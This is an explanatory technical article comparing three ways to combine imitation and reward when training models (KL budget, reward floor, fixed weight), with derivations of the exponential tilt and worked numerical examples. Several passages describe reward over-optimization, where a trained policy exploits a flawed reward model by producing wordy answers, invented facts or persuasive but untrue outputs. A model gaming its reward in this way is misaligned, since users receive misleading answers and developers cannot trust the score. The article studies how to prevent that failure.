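# Imitation and reward in training: which should be the objective and which the constraint

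## The two ways to combine imitation and reward

Developers train chatbots, image generators and robots with two kinds of signal. One is behavior to imitate, such as text that people wrote or recordings of a person steering a robot arm. The other is reward, a number that rates what the system does and that training is meant to increase. Many methods combine the two, because imitation alone ties the system to its examples, including their faults, and reward alone pushes the system toward whatever earns a high number, whether or not anyone wanted it. There are two basic ways to combine them. A developer can make reward the objective and maximize it, with a constraint on how far the system moves from the imitated behavior. Or the developer can make closeness to that behavior the objective, with a minimum reward as the constraint.

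### A chatbot as the running case

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes where the imitation and reward signals came from in training OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. It then used about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model pretrained on internet text, to reproduce such answers.

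The result is a neural network that acts as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt (or, for a robot, of each action in each situation). This supervised model becomes the reference policy, the behavior that later training has to stay close to. In other settings, the reference policy is a pretrained image model, the behavior recorded in a dataset, or a set of demonstrations.

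Next the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The reward model gives each response a single score, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. Finally, the chatbot wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely.

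That score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to stand for, roughly how good the answer is for the person who asked, and nobody can compute it during training. The gap between them is not small. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. (Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the models were not far below what the data allowed.)

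Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models still gave different scores to the same answer, typically with a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Some of this variation is harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another. The gap between a good and a bad answer to the same prompt varied much less, and on reasoning prompts it hardly varied at all.

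Even so, this kind of noise can be harmful. Banerjee and colleagues give a toy case with three responses, where the worst also has the least reliable score. A policy optimized on the scores alone had a 39% chance of ending up worse than one that picks at random. Accounting for the uncertainty of each score cut that chance to 0.15%.

Optimization makes the problem worse, because a search for high scores also finds responses that the reward model overrates. Over-optimization means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls the proxy reward at that point the proxy point. Its examples of what lies beyond it are wordy answers and invented facts that give an impression of expertise. Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* adds cruder examples,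 such as repeated text and switches of language. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) charts how the true reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Besides distrust of the score, there is a second reason to stay near the reference policy, which would hold even if the score were accurate for what it measures. The reference policy has abilities that the reward does not measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, names fluency, instruction following and a sense of which responses are reasonable at all. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models lost some of these abilities, doing worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation after reinforcement learning. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

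*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a reference policy gives an unwanted response high probability, keeping the trained policy close to it preserves that high probability.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

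$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

A case with two outcomes shows how much the order of the policies in the KL formula matters. Suppose a user asks the chatbot an ambiguous question. The reference policy answers at once 90% of the time and asks a clarifying question first 10% of the time. The table compares the reference policy with several policies that training might produce. "Reverse KL" puts the trained policy first in the formula, and "forward KL" puts the reference policy first.

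| Trained policy: answers at once / asks first | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0% / 100% | 2.30 | infinite |

Reverse KL is an average over the trained policy's own responses. To estimate it, Lambert explains, one samples a response from the trained policy and takes its log probability under that policy minus its log probability under the reference policy. The result is large when the trained policy often produces something the reference policy rarely would. In the last row, the trained policy gives only responses that the reference gives a tenth of the time, so the difference is log 10, or 2.30 nats, for each one.

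Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead. It is large when the trained policy has almost stopped doing something that the reference does, and infinite when it has stopped entirely. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning image models, makes the same contrast term by term and shows that an outcome the trained policy has dropped contributes exactly zero to reverse KL. It concludes that a policy can collapse onto one kind of output "without penalty". That is a little too strong, because the dropped outcome's probability moves to other outcomes and raises their terms. In the fourth row, the total is 0.11 nats. But the penalty is small. Eliminating a habit that the reference policy shows in one response out of a hundred adds about 0.01 nats to reverse KL, whether the habit was a verbal tic or a safety warning.

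Forward KL is also what plain imitation minimizes. Take the demonstrations as the first distribution and split the logarithm:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\Vert\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log \pi_{\text{data}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log \pi].$$

The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$ being trained. The second, with its minus sign, is the standard supervised training loss, which falls as the policy gives the recorded responses more probability. Minimizing that loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing forward KL. In robotics, supervised learning on recorded states and actions is called behavior cloning. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) identifies it with minimizing forward KL, and *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) starts from the same equivalence for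 robot controllers. But *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that two other well-known imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL, use divergences that behave more like reverse KL.

This makes the terms easy to confuse. The chatbot's developers use forward KL to build the reference policy from demonstrations, but they usually switch to reverse KL to keep the chatbot near that reference during reward training. One practical advantage of reverse KL is that the chatbot already generates the samples needed to estimate it. There is some evidence that it also works better for certain tasks. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares both directions on mathematical reasoning with a small language model and finds that reverse KL performs better, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed. Forward KL could well do better on tasks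 that call for varied outputs.

### Three forms of the trade

Let $R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected proxy reward and $D(\pi)$ its reverse KL divergence from the reference policy, both averaged over prompts. The training problem has three standard forms.

| Form | Problem | What the designer specifies |
|---|---|---|
| KL-budget | maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $D(\pi) \le K$ | a distance, $K$ |
| Reward-floor | minimize $D(\pi)$ subject to $R(\pi) \ge b$ | a reward level, $b$ |
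| Weighted-sum | maximize $R(\pi) - \beta D(\pi)$ | an exchange rate, $\beta$ |

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the KL-budget form and calls a divergence limit set in advance the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization. The designer has to set this limit in nats, which are hard to picture. A budget of $K$ nats is just enough to make the policy always give a response that had probability $e^{-K}$ under the reference. Ten nats, for example, would make a response with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 certain. Divergence adds up over the words of a response, so the same budget allows less change per word in long responses than in short ones.

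In the reward-floor form, the designer sets a minimum acceptable reward. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues use this form in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They allow several rewards, each with its own floor, and argue that floors are often more intuitive to choose than weights.

That depends on the score having an interpretable scale, and a reward model's scale is partly arbitrary. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so the zero could be anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. On that scale, a floor of zero requires the model's outputs to score at least as well, on average, as the human demonstrations. Without such an anchor, a floor of 3 has no clear meaning, and it may set a different standard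 after the developers retrain the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the weighted-sum form. In this form, the designer chooses how much extra reward justifies one more nat of divergence, and learns the final reward and distance only after training. In typical implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is added at each token (a word or piece of a word).

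Shifting or rescaling the reward affects the three settings differently. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the KL-budget or weighted-sum solutions, but the floor $b$ has to rise by 5 to keep the same solution. If every score doubles, $\beta$ and $b$ also have to double, while $K$ can stay the same.

A constraint can also become a weight during training. The standard method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that the training procedure raises when the policy violates the constraint and lowers when the policy satisfies it with room to spare. In the weighted-sum form, the weight $\beta$ is set in advance and does not change.

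Some developers now use none of the three. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty to a reference policy. Their reward often comes from a program that checks the answer, and he considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. The choice between the forms matters most where no program can check the answer, or where the reference policy has something worth protecting.

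### Why the choice might matter

If the reward model in the ambiguous-question example gives 1 for asking first and 0 for answering at once, then a KL budget of 0.51 nats, a reward floor of 0.5, and a weighted sum with $\beta$ of about 0.455 all lead to the 50/50 policy in the table. The three forms trade off the same two quantities, and here they produce the same policy whichever quantity is the objective.

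Pan and colleagues introduce the reward-floor form as "a conceptual exercise" and note that its solution, like the weighted sum's, is the reference policy reweighted toward high reward. Khalafi and colleagues derive the same kind of solution but call learning with constraints and learning with weights "fundamentally different".

Reward is a natural objective because developers usually train a policy to get something better than the reference they already have. If the best choice in some situation is always the same action, keeping the policy near a more varied reference prevents it from always taking that action, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes about learning from recorded data. A KL budget at least gets the most reward possible within the permitted distance, whereas a reward floor stops at "enough" even when moving slightly further from the reference would add much more reward.

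The case for making closeness the objective starts from the fact that the reward is a proxy. If a higher score is an improvement only up to some level, it seems odd to aim for the highest score available. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest minimizing the policy's KL divergence from the pretrained policy instead, subject to each reward reaching the level beyond which it stops being a useful guide. Without that constraint, the best solution would be to leave the policy unchanged. This approach also requires someone to know where that level is for each reward.

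Both arguments assume that the two problems lead to different policies, and in the two-outcome example they did not.

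## Why the forms share their solutions when everything is exact

The policy with the highest reward within a divergence limit is also the closest policy above some reward floor, as long as the optimizer can choose any probability distribution over the responses and finds the exact optimum. If a chatbot can only answer at once or ask a clarifying question first, its expected reward determines its policy, so the three forms could hardly have different solutions. The result is less obvious when there are more responses to choose from, because many policies then earn the same expected reward.

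### From two constraints to one policy

Take one prompt with a finite number of possible responses. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference policy. A Lagrangian turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by moving the constraint into the objective, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier. For the KL-budget form, with multiplier $\beta$, it is

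$$L_{\text{budget}}(\pi, \beta) = R(\pi) - \beta\,\big(D(\pi) - K\big),$$

and for the reward-floor form, with multiplier $\lambda$, it is

$$L_{\text{floor}}(\pi, \lambda) = D(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(R(\pi) - b\big).$$

The optimizer maximizes the budget Lagrangian over policies and minimizes the floor Lagrangian. Changing the sign of the floor Lagrangian turns its minimum into a maximum, and dividing by a positive $\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best. With $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the result is

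$$-\frac{L_{\text{floor}}}{\lambda} = R(\pi) - \beta D(\pi) - b.$$

The budget Lagrangian, multiplied out, is $R(\pi) - \beta D(\pi) + \beta K$. The two expressions differ only in the constants $-b$ and $+\beta K$, which do not depend on the policy, and dropping them leaves the weighted-sum objective in both cases. The multipliers are reciprocals because they measure the same trade-off in inverse units, $\beta$ in reward per nat and $\lambda$ in nats per unit of reward.

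To find the best policy at a given $\beta$, write out the two averages and combine them:

$$R(\pi) - \beta D(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The right side would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one. Dividing the denominator by its sum, $Z(\beta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

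This is the exponential tilt. In terms of it, the objective becomes

$$R(\pi) - \beta D(\pi) = \beta \log Z(\beta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$ and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the only maximizer. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) calls this solution classical and uses it as the basis for a method of training language-model agents.

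If one response scores $\beta$ points higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, about 2.72. Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference, and a response the reference never gives still has probability zero.

The symbols vary between papers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) writes the weight on the divergence as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses $\alpha$ for the reciprocal.

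A more important difference is whether the limit on divergence applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt. Mroueh limits the average, and the solution is then a tilt for each prompt with the same $\beta$. Yang and colleagues limit each prompt, which in general requires a different $\beta$ for each. Suppose that on half the prompts all responses earn the same reward. A limit of 0.5 nats on the average lets the policy diverge by 1 nat on the other half, while a limit of 0.5 nats on each prompt does not. The equivalence with a single fixed weight applies to constraints on averages.

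### Four responses

Suppose the reference policy gives four responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reference policy's average reward is 0.75. The tilt for $\beta = 1$ multiplies the four probabilities by 1, 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086, which gives 0.5, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004. These products sum to $Z = 3.428$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

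| $\beta$ | Probabilities of the four responses | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (the reference) | 0.500 / 0.300 / 0.150 / 0.050 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.307 / 0.304 / 0.251 / 0.138 | 1.219 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.146 / 0.238 / 0.323 / 0.293 | 1.763 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 / 0.071 / 0.264 / 0.649 | 2.546 | 1.655 |
| approaching 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 3.000 | 2.996 |

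Now give one developer a budget of 0.531 nats and another a reward floor of 1.763. At $\beta = 1$, the highest value that reward minus divergence can reach is $\log Z$, or 1.232. Every policy therefore satisfies

$$R(\pi) \le 1.232 + D(\pi).$$

A policy within the budget can earn at most 1.232 + 0.531 = 1.763. A policy that meets the floor must have a divergence of at least 1.763 − 1.232 = 0.531. The tilt reaches both limits, and no other policy does, so both developers get the same policy.

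Other policies with the same reward diverge more from the reference. For example, a developer might make the best response more frequent and leave the other three in their original proportions. To reach a reward of 1.763, this policy has to give the best response 48% of the time, and its divergence from the reference is 0.766 nats. That is 0.235 nats more than the tilt's divergence, and the difference is exactly the policy's KL divergence from the tilt.

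Yang and colleagues use the same identity to show what happens when an optimizer comes close to the optimum without reaching it. If a policy stays within the budget and its reward is $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a shortfall of 0.01 leaves it within 0.01 nats. By the same algebra, a policy that meets the floor using $\delta$ nats more than necessary is within $\delta$ nats of the tilt. Two nearly perfect optimizers, one for each form, would thus end up with nearly the same policy. The budget bound weakens as $\beta$ shrinks, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the same shortfall of 0.01 allows 0.2 nats.

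### One price for each budget and each floor

In the table, both reward and divergence rise as $\beta$ falls. This is true in general, and it is easiest to see with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the tilted policy's expected reward, and its divergence is $D = \lambda R - \log Z$. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{dR}{d\lambda} = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r), \qquad \frac{dD}{d\lambda} = \lambda \operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r),$$

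where the variance measures how much the reward differs among the tilted policy's own responses. As long as it differs at all, both quantities increase strictly with $\lambda$. In the example, each budget between 0 and 2.996 nats therefore corresponds to exactly one $\beta$, and so does each floor between 0.75 and 3.

Dividing one derivative by the other gives

$$\frac{dR}{dD} = \frac{1}{\lambda} = \beta.$$

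The best expected reward available at each KL divergence forms a curve, the reward-KL frontier, and $\beta$ is its slope. A developer who allows another 0.01 nats of divergence gains about 0.01 in expected reward at $\beta = 1$, and half that at $\beta = 0.5$. The slope falls as the divergence grows, so each additional nat adds less reward.

The first nats of divergence from the reference raise the reward far more than later ones. Close to the reference, the gain in reward is approximately $\sqrt{2\,\operatorname{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)\,D}$, which has infinite slope at $D = 0$. In the example, this formula gives a gain of 0.44 for the first 0.123 nats, and the actual gain is 0.47. Mroueh proves an upper bound of the same square-root shape for every policy, however it was trained, if extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference as in a bell curve.

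Finding the $\beta$ that belongs to a given constraint is itself an optimization problem, called the dual. Substituting the tilt into each Lagrangian leaves a function of the multiplier alone. For the budget, the function is

$$\beta K + \beta \log Z(\beta), \quad \text{minimized over } \beta,$$

and for the floor, it is

$$\lambda b - \log Z(1/\lambda), \quad \text{maximized over } \lambda.$$

The derivative of the floor's dual is $b$ minus the tilted policy's expected reward, so the maximum lies where the policy earns exactly the floor. With $K = 0.531$ and $b = 1.763$, the two functions take these values:

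| $\beta$ | Dual of the budget form | Dual of the floor form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.036 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 1.763 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 1.984 | 0.090 |

Both select $\beta = 1$. At the optimum, the budget's dual equals the shared policy's reward, and the floor's dual equals the policy's divergence. Khalafi and colleagues prove a theorem for image models that covers several floors at once. They write the floor's dual as $-\log Z$ alone, which is correct only if rewards are measured relative to the floor.

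With four responses, a calculator is enough to solve the dual. For a chatbot, $Z$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over every response it could write. When $\beta$ is small, rare high-scoring responses dominate the average, so a few samples estimate it badly.

### Conditions, and constraints with no effect

The dual gives the right answer because the problem is convex. A mixture of two distributions is a distribution, its expected reward is the same weighted average of their expected rewards, and its divergence is no greater than the same weighted average of their divergences. The set of neural networks with a given architecture does not have this property in general, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their output probabilities.

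The usual theorem also requires the constraint to be strictly feasible, meaning that some policy satisfies it with strict inequality. Any positive KL budget qualifies, because the reference policy has zero divergence. A reward floor qualifies if it is below the highest reward that any response earns. In the example, no policy meets a floor of 3.1, and only the policy that always gives the fourth response meets a floor of exactly 3. The tilt approaches that policy as $\beta$ goes to zero but does not equal it for any positive $\beta$.

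If there are infinitely many responses and the rare ones have very large rewards, the sum $Z$ can be infinite, and then the tilt does not exist. Zhang rules this out by assuming a finite vocabulary, responses of limited length and bounded rewards.

A reward floor of 0.75 or lower has no effect on the solution, because the reference already meets it. The reward-floor form then returns the reference unchanged, since no other policy is as close to it. The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. The KL-budget form never returns the reference when the budget is positive and the responses differ in reward, because even a tiny move toward better responses raises the expected reward.

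At the other end, always giving the fourth response has a divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, or 2.996 nats. Budgets of 5 and 50 nats both return this policy. The budget's multiplier is zero in both cases, and reward alone determines the result.

If two responses tied for the top reward, a very large budget would allow any split of probability between them, since every split earns the same reward. A floor set at the top reward would select only the split that preserves the reference's odds. Yang and colleagues' statement that the budget problem has a unique solution applies to budgets that bind.

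### Where the result comes from

The exponential tilt is much older than chatbots, and in the early versions closeness was the objective. The statistician Solomon Kullback studied how to find the distribution closest to a given one among all those with prescribed averages. By his minimum discrimination information theorem, if one of those distributions has the exponential form, it is the closest.

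Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated this as a problem of geometry, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. The closest member of a convex set is the "I-projection" of the reference onto that set, just as the foot of a perpendicular is the closest point on a line. When the constraints fix the averages of functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$, the projection multiplies the reference by

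$$c\,\exp\big(t_1 f_1(x) + \dots + t_k f_k(x)\big),$$

apart from outcomes that the constraints exclude altogether. A binding reward floor is the case with one function, the reward, and $t_1 = 1/\beta$. Csiszár proved the result without Lagrange multipliers. He also had an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem: for any policy with the prescribed average, its divergence from the reference is its divergence from the projection plus the projection's divergence from the reference. The policy in the example that only gives the best response more often obeys it, with 0.766 = 0.235 + 0.531.

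Yang and colleagues draw the geometry for three responses, where every possible policy is a point in a triangle. Policies at equal divergence from the reference form an oval around it, and policies with equal reward form a straight line. In the budget form, the oval is fixed and the optimizer moves the line toward higher reward until it just touches the oval. In the floor form, the line is fixed and the optimizer expands the oval until the two touch. As the budget or floor varies, the points of contact trace the family of tilted policies.

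*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) brought the budget version to robot learning. The method maximizes expected return while limiting the KL divergence from the observed distribution of states and actions. The limit was meant to prevent strong conclusions from being drawn from little data. For example, a policy chosen only for its return tends to avoid any state where the robot happened to try only bad actions.

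Their solution is again a tilt, but the exponent includes both the immediate reward and the change in the estimated future value of the robot's state, since an action also affects which states come next. The developer sets the permitted divergence, and minimizing the dual gives both the temperature, which corresponds to $\beta$, and the estimates of future value.

Peters and colleagues then repeat the step, using the latest policy as the new reference, so the budget limits each step but not how far the policy can move from the original reference in total. With a fixed reward and a single situation, successive tilts multiply together, so two steps at $\beta = 2$ give the same policy as one step at $\beta = 1$. In the four-response example, the two steps measure 0.123 and 0.136 nats, but the final policy is 0.531 nats from the original reference.

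### The tilt as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of new evidence and normalizes the product to get a posterior. In the tilt, the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi_\beta$ is the posterior. Maximizing the weighted sum then means finding the policy that diverges least from the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. The penalty, by contrast, measures divergence from the prior.

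In the ambiguous-question example, the reference asks first 10% of the time. Suppose a rater would approve of an immediate answer with probability 0.4 and of a clarifying question with probability 0.8, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. At $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy answers immediately 82% of the time and asks first 18% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for a response drawn from the reference, given that the rater approved it. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy asks first 31% of the time, which matches Bayes' rule when two such raters independently approve the response.

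In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues recommend building rewards this way, from the logarithm of an estimated probability, to make it clearer what the trained model has been conditioned on. Scores from an ordinary reward model have no such meaning, so the choice of $\beta$ decides how much evidence each point of reward represents. One reader replied that KL penalties in practice are much weaker than a proper update would need, so that training is perhaps equivalent to seeing each example 50 times. In the example of the ambiguous question, 50 approvals would make the chatbot ask first almost every time.

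Korbak and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian view explains why KL-penalized training works. Pure reward maximization puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, which they consider undesirable for a language model even if the reward is perfect. The penalty makes the target a full distribution. They add that a related method, generative distributional control, gets comparable results without reinforcement learning, by minimizing forward KL to a target distribution. They conclude that the success comes from minimizing a divergence rather than maximizing reward.

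The algebra alone cannot support that conclusion, since the two descriptions have identical solutions. The comparison with generative distributional control shows that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but not that reward is unimportant, because the target distribution in that method still encodes the developer's preferences.

Whether variety is desirable also depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in translation or summarization one might want only the single best output. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. The case for variety is weaker for a system that takes actions. If variety is valuable in itself, a developer could reward it directly instead of relying on the variety in the reference.

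The Bayesian view separates two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward or the reference is poor, or training may fail to reach a correct target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) extends this approach to a range of training methods, describing each by its target distribution and the divergence it minimizes. In its experiments on mathematics, models trained for 20 epochs without a KL penalty did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones such as Apex2025. That fits the idea that the reference contains information the reward lacks.

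*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of everything that happens in a task. However, if the environment is random, tilting the distribution of trajectories makes lucky events more likely along with good decisions, and an agent controls only its decisions.

The floor form came up in a discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. A commenter, davidad, contrasted InstructGPT's weighted sum with minimizing KL divergence subject to always exceeding a reward threshold. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, replied that a weighted sum and a constraint on reward should be the same by a Lagrange multiplier argument. Buck is right if the floor is on the average reward. But always exceeding a threshold means putting a floor on every response,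 which removes low-scoring responses altogether instead of making them less likely.

In the same thread, Sam Marks gave an example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which training cannot produce the tilt. A model blends the outputs of three components: one is meant to be both true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. Training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the proportions of the blend. If the third component is the most persuasive, training puts all the weight on it, and truthfulness disappears. Selecting the most persuasive outputs of the original blend would have increased truthfulness, because the two qualities were correlated in that blend.

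Marks wrote that a small KL penalty would have changed little, because no blend of the three components matches the tilted distribution. Paul Christiano replied that with a KL penalty, this mismatch can arise only from such a limit on what the model can represent. Marks doubted that the example explains the over-optimization seen in practice.

Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one kind of high-reward output and neglect others that are equally good, a failure known as mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a sign that real training does not reach the exact tilt, which would have given equally good outputs the same odds relative to each other as in the reference.

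*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for the case where the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exact tilt approaches the reference policy with its invalid answers removed. A language model that writes one token at a time may be unable to represent that distribution, in which case the optimizer selects from the policies the model can represent.

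Suppose there are two policies. One repeats a single valid answer and has a reward of 1 and a divergence of 5 nats. The other gives varied answers, 95% of them valid, and has a divergence of 0.5 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the varied policy has the higher weighted sum, 0.90 against 0.50. With $\beta = 0.01$, the repetitive policy has the higher sum, 0.950 against 0.945.

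## Where the forms come apart

With $K = 0.531$, $b = 1.763$ and $\beta = 1$, the three forms gave the same policy in the four-response example, but those settings match only for that example's scores. A developer usually fixes one of the settings in advance. If the scores later change because the team retrains the reward model, or turn out to be wrong for some responses, the old setting leads to a different policy in each form.

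### Shifted and rescaled scores

The table shows what happens to the optimal policy when the developer changes the scores but keeps the old setting. Its entries hold when the constraints are binding and apply to averages over prompts.

| Change to the scores | KL budget $K$ | Fixed weight $\beta$ | Reward floor $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $c$ to every score | same policy | same policy | new policy, unless $b$ also rises by $c$ |
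| Add a different constant for each prompt | same policy | same policy | new policy, unless the constants average zero |
| Multiply every score by $k > 0$ | same policy | new policy, unless $\beta$ also grows by the factor $k$ | new policy, unless $b$ also grows by the factor $k$ |
| Multiply by a different factor for each prompt | new policy | new policy | new policy |

Kallus (2025) states the first three results for the budget and the fixed weight in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, and applies them. Reward models normally assume a formula that links score differences to the odds of a preference. If the formula is wrong, the scale of the scores is wrong too. Under a KL budget, only the scores' relative sizes within and across prompts matter, so Kallus can train a policy without assuming the formula.

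A wrong scale pushes the other two forms in opposite directions. If every score in the four-response example doubles, $\beta = 1$ acts like $\beta = 0.5$ did before, and the divergence rises from 0.531 to 1.655 nats. A floor of 1.763 on the doubled scores asks for only 0.88 on the old scale, which takes about 0.01 nats. (A floor of exactly zero is an exception, since multiplying it changes nothing.)

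Shifts have no effect under a budget or a fixed weight, but they are a problem for a floor, and they can be large. On reasoning prompts, they accounted for almost all of the disagreement among Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models. A floor is affected by whatever part of the shifts doesn't average out over prompts.

Some training algorithms rescale the scores prompt by prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the strength of the tilt as $1/(\beta\sigma)$ instead of $1/\beta$. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a prompt the policy gets right half the time, and about 0.1 on one it gets right 1% of the time. The same $\beta$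 therefore constrains the policy only a fifth as much on the harder prompt. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), subtracting the average without dividing by $\sigma$ treats rewards similarly to ordinary RLHF.

Changing the reference policy also changes the effect of a given $\beta$ or budget. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the settings needed for 90% valid answers. If 10% of the reference's answers are valid, $\beta$ must be 0.23. If half are valid, it must be 0.45, and if 90% are already valid, no reward pressure is needed. The matching budgets are 1.76, 0.37 and 0 nats, while the floor is 0.9 in all three cases. When a program checks the answers, the floor is therefore the easiest setting to interpret and to carry over to another model.

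### One score far too high

Now suppose the reward model gives the fourth response a score of 10, although its true value is 0. The response might be a fluent answer with invented facts. The other three scores are correct, so the reference policy's true reward is 0.600. The developers keep the settings they chose when the scores were 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Policy | Probability of response 4 | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
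|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 1.10 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Floor of 1.763 | 11.6% | 1.76 | 0.607 | 0.036 |
| Budget of 0.531 nats | 38.5% | 4.33 | 0.484 | 0.531 |
| Fixed weight, $\beta = 1$ | 99.8% | 9.98 | 0.003 | 2.97 |

Under the fixed weight, seven extra points of score multiply the odds of the fourth response by another $e^7$, or about 1,100, with no cap on how far the policy can move. The budget caps that movement at 0.531 nats, which limits the probability of the fourth response to about 39%, however high the false score.

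The floor stops it much earlier, because the inflated score makes the target easy to reach. No response scores below zero, so giving the fourth response 17.6% of the time would satisfy the floor even if all the others scored zero. A larger error makes the floor even easier to satisfy. With a false score of 100, the reference already averages 5.6, so the reward-floor form returns it unchanged, which prevents both harm and improvement. Even with the smaller error in the table, the true reward rises by only 0.007.

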